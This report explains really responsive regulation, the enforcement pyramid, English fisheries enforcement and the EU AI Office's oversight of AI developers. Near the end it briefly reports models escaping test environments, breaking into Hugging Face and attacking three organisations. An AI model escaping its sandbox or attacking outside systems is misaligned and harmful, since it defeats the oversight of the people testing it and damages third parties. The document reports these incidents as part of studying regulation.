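# Baldwin and Black's really responsive regulation and the oversight of AI developers

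## Responsive regulation and what Baldwin and Black added

Really responsive regulation is a framework for officials who enforce rules on firms. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, legal scholars at the London School of Economics, proposed it in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). They built it on an older theory, responsive regulation, which takes its name from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Baldwin and Black thought the older theory dealt well with how to react to a firm that misbehaves, but was much less helpful on how an agency detects misbehaviour, copes with a small budget and rival agencies, or learns whether its efforts work. Officials face these difficulties whether they oversee nursing homes, fishing fleets or companies that build AI systems.

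A long dispute about punishment and persuasion lies behind both works. One camp held that companies comply only when they face tough sanctions, the other that gentle persuasion works. When Ayres and Braithwaite wrote, most scholars of regulation favored punishment and suspected that industry had captured the regulators, while most regulators favored persuasion and thought the scholars had little idea of how anyone gets results.

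Ayres and Braithwaite replaced the dispute with the question of when a regulator should punish and when it should persuade. Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and watching inspections in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes, and had found that the same manager might act from greed on one occasion and from duty on another. Some profit-making nursing homes agreed to expensive changes even where the authority never prosecuted anyone. Firms acting from self-interest will therefore take advantage of an agency that only persuades. An agency that mostly punishes will insult the managers who meant to comply and waste money, since a highly punitive mining inspectorate "will spend more time in court than in mines".

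They drew on John Scholz for the timing. He had modelled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both betray than if both cooperate. In his example of a factory that emits sulphur, the agency can be flexible about technical breaches or insist on the letter of the rules, and the firm can comply or evade.

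| | Agency is flexible | Agency insists on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

If the agency and the firm meet only once, both have reason to defect, and they end up in the bottom right-hand corner. If they meet repeatedly, the agency can use a strategy called tit-for-tat, in which it cooperates until the firm cheats, then punishes the firm, and forgives it as soon as it complies again. A firm that cheats for one round saves $1 million, but in the next round it pays $4 million instead of $2 million to win back the agency's trust. On these figures, cheating is profitable only if the firm values the next round's money at less than half of this round's, either because it is impatient or because it doubts there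 will be a next round.

### The two pyramids

The enforcement pyramid ranks the responses an agency can use to carry out this strategy. In Ayres and Braithwaite's version, the inspector starts at the base by trying to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter, then imposes civil fines, then brings a criminal prosecution. If the firm still does not comply, the agency can shut down the plant or temporarily suspend the firm's licence and, at the top of the pyramid, revoke the licence permanently. Each layer's width represents its share of enforcement activity, so the wide base reflects an expectation that persuasion will resolve most cases. The steps vary by industry. Ayres and Braithwaite thought this set might suit workplace safety or nursing homes but would not suit banking.

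Sanctions are graduated because an agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air will hardly ever use it, and the station knows this. With milder sanctions available, the agency can plausibly act on a minor breach. Graduated sanctions also stop a firm from gaining by holding out for a cheaper settlement, which it can otherwise do even when compliance would cost less than the eventual penalty. The different levels also address different motives. Persuasion may move a conscientious manager and fines a calculating one, while the loss of a licence stops a firm that responds to neither.

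Ayres and Braithwaite went further and argued that the more severe the sanction at the top, the more an agency can rely on persuasion at the bottom. They called such agencies "benign big guns". Their evidence came from a study of ninety-six Australian regulators, in which Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite found a cluster of agencies with enormous powers that they almost never used; the central bank, for example, could take over other banks. The association is suggestive, but Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that the study had no adequate measure of whether these agencies achieved their goals.

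They drew another pyramid for whole industries, which readers easily confuse with the enforcement pyramid. In this one, the government chooses a form of regulation for an entire industry, and the conduct of any one firm matters less. It begins by letting the industry regulate itself. If the industry abuses that freedom, the government moves to enforced self-regulation, under which each firm writes its own rules and the state approves them and enforces them when the firm does not. Next comes command regulation, in which the state writes the rules and officials decide when to punish breaches. At the peak, the state still writes the rules, but punishment is automatic. A threat to move an industry up this pyramid can lead trade associations to press their members to behave, because one reckless firm may bring heavier regulation on all of them.

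Ayres and Braithwaite did not intend either pyramid as a recipe. They wrote that there are "no optimal or best regulatory solutions", only ones that fit a given time and place better than others. In a later web page, *responsive regulation*, Braithwaite describes starting at the base of the pyramid as a presumption and treats flexible listening as more fundamental than the pyramid itself.

Evidence on whether responsive regulation works is mixed. Braithwaite lists publications supporting it, including a systematic review of corporate crime deterrence and over a hundred working papers from a research centre on taxation, many of them qualitative. Etienne, writing in a magazine published by the London School of Economics, cited several empirical studies in which responsive enforcement did not work as the theory predicts. The regulation blog Regulatory Frontlines surveyed the evidence in *Responsive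 regulation (4)* (2020) and concluded that whether responsive regulation outperforms the alternatives "depends". It also found that half of the reported improvements were not quantified. Its conclusion seems the safest of the three, because researchers can rarely compare two regulatory strategies on the same measure.

### Objections to the enforcement pyramid

Baldwin and Black collected the criticisms of responsive regulation made since 1992. Some challenge the premise that an agency can safely start with mild measures. Where a breach could cause a catastrophe, the agency may not have time to work up through letters and fines, and may have to start with some of its most severe sanctions. Defenders of persuasion reply that firms comply more willingly with an agency they regard as fair, so the agency should try talking first wherever possible. That argument is strong for tax returns but very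 weak when the first failure would be a disaster. The objection about catastrophes weakens the presumption that agencies should start with the mildest measure, but it doesn't undermine ranking sanctions by severity.

Responsive regulation can also struggle when the regulator is not the main influence on the firm. Competitors' prices or industry habits often matter more, and escalating against a firm that is barely listening wastes money. Some scholars would rather sort firms by why they break the rules and choose the response accordingly. Braithwaite later accepted part of this. He kept negotiation as the starting point, but proposed restorative methods for well-meaning firms, deterrence for calculating ones, and licence removal for incompetent or irrational ones. Baldwin and Black regard the change as a real break with the game theory, which had assumed a rational player.

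Responsive regulation also assumes that a single regulator deals with a single firm. In 2005 Baldwin and Black studied enforcement at the UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), conducting fifty interviews across seven fields, including sea fisheries. Defra, local authorities and the police were all responsible for tackling illegal rubbish dumping, and four bodies shared responsibility for the rules on the group of diseases that includes mad cow disease. A firm overseen by several agencies may not know which official to heed, and may miss one agency's carefully graduated warning among messages from the others.

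An agency may also lack the sanctions it needs. Richard Macrory's 2006 review of penalties in the UK found that many regulators had no serious sanction to hold in reserve. Courts often imposed fines too low to worry a calculating offender, especially a small itinerant business with no reputation to lose. Elsewhere the only available sanction, such as revoking a major utility's licence, was so severe that nobody believed the threat. Ayres and Braithwaite had foreseen this credibility problem and prescribed intermediate sanctions, but an agency cannot legislate them for itself. Even an agency with a full range of sanctions may hesitate to use them because it fears a political backlash or lacks evidence that would stand up in court.

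Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, objected to the pyramid on principle because it bases the severity of the response on whether the firm cooperates, not on how much harm it has done. A company that injures many people and apologises may receive only advice, while one that commits a trivial breach and argues about it may be prosecuted. Guidelines can limit this unfairness, but Baldwin and Black warn that they may burden the agency with procedure and settle important policy out of public view. Better information would not answer Yeung's objection, which is about the purpose of penalties.

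The last of the main objections is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Ayres and Braithwaite took it seriously, partly because of the Australian study. The cooperative agencies in that study tended to regulate few firms in a single industry, send the same inspectors to the same companies, and recruit from the trade. These conditions encourage both trust and corruption. Rotating the inspectors or limiting their discretion would reduce the danger but sacrifice the cooperation.

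Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy was to add a third party, which they called tripartism. The state gives a public interest group access to all the information the regulator has, a place in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and the same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator. In workplace safety, for example, an elected union representative would accompany the inspector and could take the case to court if the inspector dropped it. Industry might capture the group as well, so they wanted rival groups and rival candidates to be able to compete for the role. Baldwin and Black report doubts that such groups could turn into shadow regulators, that people would quarrel over whom they represent, and that negotiations could stall.

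### Five further things to respond to

Several of these objections arise because the enforcement pyramid focuses on how a firm behaves when an agency confronts it, although much of the outcome depends on other things. Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky's "smart regulation" had already added trade associations and firms themselves as sources of pressure, and risk-based regulation had directed inspectors towards the firms that posed the greatest risk. Baldwin and Black argued that a regulator should respond to five things besides the firm's compliance. An invented agency, to which AI developers must report serious failures of their systems, can illustrate each.

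**Attitudinal setting** means the working habits, culture and ways of thinking that shape how a firm reacts to regulation. It covers more than whether the firm gets on with its inspector. Research on compliance distinguishes firms that accept the regulator's aims from those that merely give in, resist, play games with the rules or disengage. Baldwin and Black want the regulator to consider the firm's market position and goals as well. Suppose that engineers at one developer see a failure report as an admission of bad work, so they discuss failures only among themselves. A larger fine for late reports may make them more secretive. The agency might learn more by accepting the technical reviews that the engineers already write for one another.

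**Institutional environment** covers the laws, politics, resources, norms and other bodies that enable or constrain a regulator. The term applies to the regulator's own surroundings as much as to the firm's. The invented agency may have the legal power to suspend a developer's product while a minister is courting that developer for a new data centre. The top layers of the agency's pyramid are then unavailable in practice, and it has to plan without them or find allies.

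Baldwin and Black use **regulatory logic** to mean the assumptions about behaviour on which a tool rests. An agency that fines a firm assumes the firm weighs costs, while one that offers training assumes the firm wants to comply but does not know how. Problems arise when an agency combines tools whose assumptions conflict. If the invented agency invites candid reports so that the whole industry can learn, but its lawyers use the first one to prosecute its author, the agency should expect few more reports. Firms can also respond differently to the same tool, since some care little about being publicly named and others fear it more than a fine. This makes it hard to fix in advance the single ranking by severity that the enforcement pyramid requires.

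**Performance sensitivity** is a regulator's ability to measure whether its methods achieve its objectives and to change them if they do not. Agencies commonly count inputs, such as inspections, or check that staff followed procedure. They less often measure whether a programme met its goals, or whether the world changed in the way the agency exists to bring about. The invented agency might receive forty reports one year and ninety the next. Developers could be having more failures or reporting them more honestly, and only an independent check, perhaps a survey of their customers, would help to tell which. This gap in measurement matters because of off-screen activity, meaning conduct that harms the agency's objectives but goes undetected or lies outside the rules.

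The remaining addition is **change**. Objectives, technologies, markets and laws shift, and a regulator has to notice when these shifts alter any of the other elements. If the agency designed its reporting form for systems that answer questions, and developers begin to sell systems that make purchases on a user's behalf, the form may have no place to report the most serious failures.

The number of these elements varies slightly across Baldwin and Black's writings. Their later article *Really responsive risk-based regulation* lists five, and merges a firm's behaviour, attitude and culture into one.

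### Five tasks and a table of questions

Baldwin and Black also divided enforcement into five tasks, because a method that serves one may damage another. The initials spell DREAM.

Detecting, the first task, includes finding breaches, estimating how many go unnoticed, and judging whether a firm could obey every rule and still defeat their purpose. Responding means developing the rules and tools that the agency will need. The Defra research identified more than forty enforcement tools in use in the UK, the US and Australia, though few regulators have anything close to the full range. Enforcing means applying those tools to firms. Assessing means finding out whether they work, and modifying means changing them if they do not, which may include replacing the current form of regulation with something like a tax or a market in permits.

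Baldwin and Black stress that the tasks overlap, even though they are listed in sequence. A speed camera detects offences and discourages them at the same time. Prosecution can hinder detection, because alienated firms may stop volunteering information, which leaves the agency less able to detect breaches or measure its own results. Defra had a similar experience with its controls on cultivating uncultivated land. Prosecutions under vague laws led to acrimonious litigation, the National Farmers' Union stopped cooperating, and the department's advisory work with farmers suffered. Weak detection also hinders the later tasks, since an agency that cannot estimate undetected breaches cannot assess its methods and has no sound basis for modifying them.

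In the article's central table, Baldwin and Black set the six concerns (compliance and the five additions) against the five tasks, giving thirty cells with one or more questions in each. On regulatory logic, a regulator developing responses should ask, "Are tools consistent or at tension?" On change, it should ask whether new tools can be "resourced/ legislated for". The questions about attitudes differ by task. In detection, the regulator considers whether traditions in the trade or in the agency itself hide misconduct; in assessment, whether they corrupt the data; and in modification, whether the agency's own policymakers recognise when a method is outdated. The question "Are objectives clear?" appears in seven of the thirty cells. The repetition is justified because an agency that has not settled what it wants cannot decide which conduct to look for or what would count as success.

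The framework has no rule for turning the answers into a choice of tool. The table does not specify how many warnings should come before a fine, or how to weigh a hostile company culture against a small budget. Baldwin and Black describe their contribution as "not so much a set of ready answers" as a reframing, and they anticipate the objection that it is too eclectic. They reply that each approach has strengths and weaknesses that vary with the setting, and that the framework can at least identify them. Random inspection, for instance, is good at detection, while responsive regulation gives little help to an agency that lacks the tools it needs.

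Baldwin and Black also ask whether the framework requires more analysis than an ordinary agency can manage. They answer that an agency that neglects these questions will operate blindly and fail to adapt. That is a good reason to want the thirty sets of answers, but it does not show that an agency short of inspectors could obtain them.

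## Sea fisheries in England, where the framework was worked out

Baldwin and Black drew their main example from English sea fishing. Their study, which Defra had requested, ran from August to November 2005. Besides fisheries, it covered pesticides, illegal dumping, cattle identification, imported fruit and vegetables, the ozone layer and the cultivation of uncultivated land. All the interviews were with Defra policymakers, lawyers and field staff, so the study doesn't record how farmers and skippers saw officials. For most of the facts about fishing, the article relies on the National Audit Office's *Fisheries Enforcement in England* (2003). The office, which audits public spending for Parliament, analysed Defra's records for 2000 and 2001 and consulted fishermen, fishing companies and trade bodies.

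The European Union's Common Fisheries Policy set quotas on how much of each stock a fleet could land, and regulated nets, seasons and the minimum size of fish. Skippers recorded their own catches, and officials used those records to track how much of each quota remained. Defra's Sea Fisheries Inspectorate, with about 60 inspectors, enforced the rules in England.

### Detecting what skippers did not declare

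On any day of fishing, a vessel had less than a one per cent chance of being inspected at sea, and the chance of an inspection on landing was about six per cent. A thorough inspection took three to five hours, and the coast had hundreds of possible landing sites. Officials cross-checked 60 to 70 per cent of the paperwork, but the papers could match because the skipper and the buyer had both falsified them.

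Defra recorded about 250 infringements a year, and the National Audit Office had several reasons to think there were many more. For Irish Sea cod in 2000, the landings figure that scientists used to assess the stock differed from the declared figure by 127 per cent, although boats from several countries fished there and nobody could say whose records were wrong. Aaron Hatcher and colleagues had asked 69 fishermen about the previous year. Twenty said they had landed at least 25 per cent more than their quota, and another thirty said they had exceeded it by less than 10 per cent. The sample is small, but fishermen had little reason to exaggerate their own offences.

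One prosecution shows how such off-screen activity worked. Fish agents passed valuable sole through a market and recorded it as another species, so that it did not count against the sole quota. Inspectors missed this because each consignment was small. Defra's investigators took fifteen months to build the case, and estimated that £180,000 of illegal fish had gone through the market in 2000 alone. Yet some of those involved did not think they had been dishonest, because the agents had paid both tax on the fish and the levy that the Sea Fish Industry Authority, a public body, collected on first sales.

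The levy records suggest that Baldwin and Black were a little too pessimistic about detection. They repeat the auditors' finding that the number of undetected breaches was "impossible to determine", but an estimate may have been possible. Customs officials already estimated tobacco smuggling by comparing what people said they smoked with legal supplies, and Defra could have compared levy payments with declared landings, but its lawyers advised that it could not use the data. The Authority also feared that firms would report less accurately if it passed their figures to an enforcement agency, which would have made the comparison less reliable.

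### Why dead fish damaged the records

Quotas limited how much fish a boat could land but didn't control what it caught. The waters around England hold mixed stocks, so a skipper who had used up his sole quota could still catch sole while fishing for something else. To stay within the law, he had to throw it back, though much of it was already dead. Fishermen told the National Audit Office that they supported conservation but did not see how this contributed to it. One industry representative said that a fisherman who had a chance to misreport his catch would often take the risk rather than discard the fish.

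Baldwin and Black treat this as a clash between the fishermen's attitudinal setting and the tool Defra was using. Self-reporting relies on skippers' cooperation, but skippers thought the rule behind the reports was absurd. A skipper who landed the fish anyway had to leave it out of the declaration. This hid the breach and also made Defra's landing figures too low, so Defra could not tell how much of the quota was left or whether its enforcement was working. Scientists also had worse data for assessing the stock. Fishermen already thought the scientists were about a year behind what they themselves saw at sea, and poor data was unlikely to change their minds.

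It is uncertain how much misreporting came from this clash. Defra thought the industry was using it as an excuse, and the auditors concluded that fishermen broke the rules mainly for money. Both motives appear in Hatcher's survey, in which 84 per cent of the fishermen questioned thought quotas did not conserve stocks and nearly 70 per cent said their peers regarded breaking them as "basically wrong but an economic necessity". If money was the main motive, a more sensible discard rule would have improved the records without making them reliable.

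### Tools that were missing and tools that clashed

The most direct remedy was to let boats land the surplus fish, with the proceeds going to research or enforcement, but European law prohibited this. Defra also had few options between a written warning and a prosecution. About half of the recorded cases from 2000 ended in a written warning. Denmark's fisheries directorate could impose fines on the spot and suspend a licence for up to a month without going to court. In England only a court could do either, and courts had suspended licences in four cases. Prosecutions were also slow, and one vessel committed offences on four further occasions before its first case reached court.

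Fines were too small to deter cheating, given the low odds of detection. In the cases that the National Audit Office sampled, the average penalty was 1.7 times the value of the infringement. A skipper who keeps the gain and cares only about money can expect to profit from cheating unless the chance of a fine exceeds 1 ÷ 1.7, or about 59 per cent. Inspectors met about six per cent of landings, so Defra would have needed much larger fines or much better detection, but it didn't control the courts or the size of its budget.

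Defra shared enforcement with other bodies. Twelve local Sea Fisheries Committees had their own inspectors, the Royal Navy patrolled under contract, and a private company flew surveillance aircraft. Fishermen were unsure how the Committees' work differed from the Inspectorate's and complained of duplicate inspections.

The most telling example of tools in conflict is the uncultivated-land prosecutions, which lost Defra the cooperation of the farmers' union. Advice works only if farmers describe their plans frankly to officials, and farmers who expect those plans to be used as evidence have good reason not to. Baldwin and Black use the episode to argue that before adding a tool, an agency should check how its regulatory logic affects the other tools. The example supports them, although prosecutions under a clearer law might have caused less bitterness. Fisheries officers ran a similar risk,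 because the same officer inspected the catch and advised the skipper on new rules.

### Counting inspections

Defra wanted to conserve fish stocks, but the size of a stock depends on many things besides enforcement, including changes in the sea. Officials also had no count of undetected breaches, so they measured the Inspectorate's activity. Its targets covered patrol days, boardings, flying hours and the share of landings inspected. An inspectorate could meet all of these targets even as cod stocks collapsed. Defra later described the probability of inspection as "probably the best readily obtainable measure of effectiveness".

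The department had considered setting a target for infringements detected, but feared that inspectors would then record minor offences that were easy to find and neglect hidden ones that did more harm. That fear was reasonable, because infringement counts already depended heavily on who recorded them. The Navy reported every offence it found at sea, while coastal inspectors generally did not record minor ones. In 2000 English inspectors recorded 86 offences on land. Their Scottish counterparts, who dealt with about two and a half times the tonnage, recorded 1,361 in the financial year 2000–01. Scottish crews may have broken more rules, or Scottish officials may have recorded a larger share of the offences they found.

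The National Audit Office suggested measuring the value of illegal landings intercepted. This would have directed inspectors towards serious offences, but a rising figure could mean either better inspection or more crime. Keeping consistent records was a more modest aim, and progress on publishing them was slow. *The control and enforcement of fisheries in England*, by the environmental law charity ClientEarth, later found that the public still could not easily get data on infringements, even though officials kept a national register.

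Even if Defra had learned which methods worked, it would have struggled to change them. Ten inspectors covered 13,000 tonnes of landings in the South East, while fifteen covered 47,000 tonnes in the South West. Tonnage is only a rough guide to need, but the department could do little about a mismatch because it no longer transferred staff compulsorily. Budget rules also prevented it from using money saved on sea patrols to pay for more inspectors ashore. Baldwin and Black found many field inspectors eager to rethink their methods, but policymakers tended to move on to the next problem once a scheme was in place.

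### A hypothetical market in quotas

To show how the framework applies to a proposal, Baldwin and Black imagine that Defra adopts individual transferable quotas. Each fisherman would own the right to catch and sell a specific quantity of fish, and could sell that right. New Zealand and Iceland already had such systems. The market would take over some of Defra's work, such as allocating catches, but inspectors would still enforce the other rules.

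Detection might improve. New Zealand fishermen had become more willing to inform on offenders because they saw illegal fishing as theft of their own quota. In developing its response, Defra would need ways to identify fishermen who regulated themselves well, and powers to check that permits were valid and that trades did not defeat its conservation targets. For enforcement, it would probably have to move staff from ordinary inspection to validating permits. Defra would also have to reconsider whom it inspected. If it relied on risk scores and prosecuted fishermen who were learning through the market to police themselves, it could undo the benefit.

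Assessment becomes harder with quota trading because compliance has two meanings. A boat that lands twice its original allocation has complied with the trading rules if it bought the extra quota, but a database built for fixed limits may list it as an offender. Defra would have to align that database with the trading records before it could judge the whole system. Before modifying anything, it should also ask whether a market would lock in one pattern of fishing, since people who have paid for quota will resist losing it and the Common Fisheries Policy might change.

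These questions are useful, and an official thinking only about whether fishermen obey would probably miss several of them. But they do not settle whether Defra should adopt the scheme. Defra thought its existing quota system had the same practical effect. The National Audit Office was less sure, because the law did not recognise fishermen's rights to their allocations and producers' organisations often pooled them. The example also leaves out discards, though a fisherman who owns a quota still has reason to throw back small fish and save the allowance for better ones.

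### Is the framework too demanding or too eclectic?

The fisheries case partly supports Baldwin and Black's warning that an agency which neglects their questions may be "shooting in the dark". Defra could have asked its coastal inspectors to record offences consistently with little effort, and without those records it could not direct its few inspectors well. The warning is less useful when answering a question requires modelling a hundred stocks or changing data law. An agency with 60 inspectors must decide which questions to leave unanswered, and the framework has no method for ranking them.

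Baldwin and Black answer the charge of eclecticism by saying that the best method varies with the setting, which is true but gives an official little help in choosing. Two competent officials could answer every question about tradable quotas in the same way and still disagree about adopting them, because one cares more about fish stocks and the other about jobs in small ports. Baldwin and Black are more convincing when they add that their questions keep open the option of replacing the whole regime. The discard rule created an incentive to misreport that better-targeted inspections would never have removed, and an agency has to look beyond enforcement to see that.

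The fisheries case therefore supports using the framework to diagnose problems. Baldwin and Black use it to trace how a rule that fishermen thought senseless corrupted the data that officials needed for everything else. But the National Audit Office had used ordinary audit methods to find most of the individual faults five years before the article appeared, and Baldwin and Black's contribution was to connect them.

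The case cannot show that using the framework leads to better results, because Defra had not used it. The department had already extended satellite monitoring and required larger boats to land at designated ports before the 2005 study began. It was also under outside pressure to reform. In a statement to Parliament, the fisheries minister, Ben Bradshaw (2004), acknowledged criticism from the European Commission, the auditors and a parliamentary committee. A test of the framework would compare similar agencies with and without it, or one agency before and after adopting it, on a result such as the amount of undeclared fish. After the credit crisis of 2007–2009 had damaged confidence in risk-based regulation, Black and Baldwin examined how the framework fits with that approach. This work extends the argument to another field but does not test whether agencies that follow the framework do better.

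### Tests of the older theory

Researchers have tested responsive regulation, the 1992 theory, more directly, though not often. The review on Regulatory Frontlines began with more than 1,000 journal articles that cite Ayres and Braithwaite's book and narrowed them to 30. In a particularly relevant test, *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) used a survey of large Australian businesses about the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Between mid-2004 and mid-2005, 999 businesses returned the questionnaire. The test concerned how firms perceived the agency's reactions and their own during investigation and enforcement, so presumably fewer than 999 had relevant experience.

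Nielsen and Parker separated the tit-for-tat version of the theory from a restorative version, which puts more weight on fair treatment and repairing harm. They found little evidence that tit-for-tat happened in practice. Where it did, they found a little evidence that it changed firms' behaviour, but none that it changed their attitudes. For restorative treatment, they found clearer evidence of an effect on attitudes, but none of an effect on behaviour. These results fit poorly with a theory that expects one pyramid to change both. However, because tit-for-tat was rare, the survey provided little evidence of how well it works when an agency follows it consistently.

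A further analysis of the same survey, Parker and Nielsen's *The Fels Effect* (2011), is more favourable to the theory. It divided the businesses into those that found the Commission threatening, those that did not, and a minority that thought it both strong and fair. This minority had better attitudes towards the law and managed their compliance better. Fear of the Commission had some effect, but only on compliance management. Both results rely on businesses' own reports, and a firm that already takes the law seriously may be more inclined to call its regulator fair.

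Parker and Nielsen also concluded that a firm's resources and management style probably explain its compliance better than its opinion of the regulator does. Baldwin and Black had urged regulators to consider factors like these, which they called attitudinal setting. The finding gives that part of their framework some indirect support, although the survey was not designed to test it and did not address the other four additions.

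## The EU AI Act and its AI Office

No regulator can inspect everything, so a risk-based regulator decides what to examine and what to leave alone according to the risk it thinks each firm or activity poses. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, also sorts AI systems by risk. In their 2010 article, Black and Baldwin found several weaknesses in risk-based regulation that matter for AI.

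### What a risk score can miss

A risk-based agency starts from the harms it wants to prevent rather than the rules it has to enforce. It decides how much risk it will tolerate, scores each firm on how much damage it could do and how likely that damage is, and sends more staff to firms with high scores. Agencies had always neglected some firms, and one merit of scoring is that they have to admit it.

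However, the scores come from past experience, and officials can become so attached to them that they overlook anything new. Black and Baldwin call this "model myopia". Before the crisis of 2007–2009, financial regulators assumed that banks made the system safer by bundling loans together and selling them to investors, because this spread the risk. Instead, it concentrated risk and made institutions vulnerable to one another's failures. Risk scoring was not the only cause, since banks in Australia and Canada came through the crisis far better although their regulators also had well-developed risk-based systems.

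Scoring firms one at a time can also hide harms that are small at each firm but large in total. A minor failing shared by hundreds of firms may not give any of them a high score. Black and Baldwin cite research on rail safety, where a regulator may concentrate on crashes that kill many people at once and neglect common minor accidents that together kill as many or more. The regulator may do this because a big crash does more damage to its reputation.

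Black and Baldwin invent two companies to show how a risk score can conceal a policy choice. Scatterco poses 90 units of risk and Millco poses 80. Spending £5,000 on enforcement would cut Millco's risk to 20 but Scatterco's only to 70, because Scatterco is disorganised and spread over many sites. A regulator that targets the firm with the highest score therefore removes 20 units of risk when it could have removed 60. It might still have good reasons to tackle Scatterco, but it should state them openly. Adding points to a firm's score for being uncooperative will send inspectors where they achieve least, while subtracting points will reward firms for resisting.

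Black and Baldwin's remedy is to assess separately how readily a firm will change, which they call an "amenability analysis". They also support random inspections, provided that inspectors look beyond the usual risk indicators, and they commend Canada's banking regulator for setting up a committee of supervisors and senior managers to identify emerging risks. Regulators can also check old assessments against later events. Some that did so found that their supervisors had overrated firms' management and controls by about 30 per cent. Black and Baldwin concede that amenability is hard to estimate when harmful events are rare, and the most serious AI failures are rare.

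### Fry's criticism of the AI Act's tiers

The AI Act ranks uses of AI instead of scoring individual firms. It has four tiers.

| Tier | Example | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring | A ban |
| High | Software that helps decide who gets a job | Risk management, an assessment before sale and registration |
| Limited | A chatbot | Telling users that they are dealing with AI |
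| Minimal | Software that sorts parcels | Nothing specific |

Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, cites Black and Baldwin's 2010 article and draws on other work by Black to criticise these tiers. Regulators usually define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its impact. This definition works for food poisoning, because inspectors can measure bacteria and know what they do to people. But officials may not know what harm a new AI system could cause or how likely that harm is. Fry calls such cases "unknown unknowns" and argues that the word "risk" is misleading for them, because it suggests that somebody has calculated the danger and has it under control.

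Fry also argues that the tiers reflect the values of the people who wrote them. One example is an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returns a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women. Fry argues that the Act treats this as a minimal risk, although such stereotypes can affect the course of people's lives. As with the rail accidents, each search does little harm, but there are a great many of them.

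The argument about uncertainty is sound but only partly applies to the tiers. Legislators can ban social scoring because they object to it, without estimating any probabilities. Fry's main example of uncertainty is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The Act regulates their developers in a separate chapter, outside the four tiers. The argument about values is stronger, because legislators chose which harms to rank highly and Fry finds little justification for their choices.

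Supporters reply that tiers protect lives and fundamental rights while leaving harmless software alone. The Australian government used the example of parcel sorting to make this point when it considered a similar law. Kristo Lehtonen of the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, whose essay Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, considers Europe's risk-based model the most sustainable in the long run. An agency that cannot calculate risks must also still decide where to send its staff, and published tiers at least let companies and critics see that decision. Fry's criticism is therefore a better reason to justify and revise the tiers than to abolish them.

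Fry ends by proposing the five enforcement tasks as a basis for further analysis but does not carry out that analysis. The application to the AI Office below is original to this report, and Fry, Black and Baldwin are not responsible for its judgments.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

The AI Office is the European Commission body that enforces the Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. All these providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must keep technical documentation. The Act presumes that a model may pose "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from attack and report serious incidents.

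These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers. The Office can demand documents and other information. It can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary. It can also require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.

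The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion. The same maximum applies to a provider that withholds information or refuses access to its model, according to a legal guide by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

The Office has few staff to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the Office's evaluation unit at 36. The Office's AI safety unit had about 40 in the autumn. By comparison, the English fisheries inspectorate had about 60 inspectors. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of independent experts.

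So far the Office has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, discussed them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests covered how developers protect their models from theft, what access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Asking many companies about the same subject is a sensible way to find a failing they share, which scoring each firm separately can miss.

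In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. In one, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

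### Detecting failures that companies may not report

The Office relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil society groups complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for instance by checking how much computing power a developer used and what its safety tests found. Defra's experience with skippers' catch records supports that request.

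Incident reports are also limited because companies can disagree about what counts as serious. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although officials knew about it and were in contact with the company. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. While the threshold remains vague, officials can learn little from the absence of a report.

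The Act may not cover some of the conduct that most worries the Office, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. Bloomberg's sources thought the summer's incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act applies. If the exemption holds, these break-ins are off-screen activity even though they were widely reported. Black and Baldwin warned that an official who looks for risks will find some that no rule covers.

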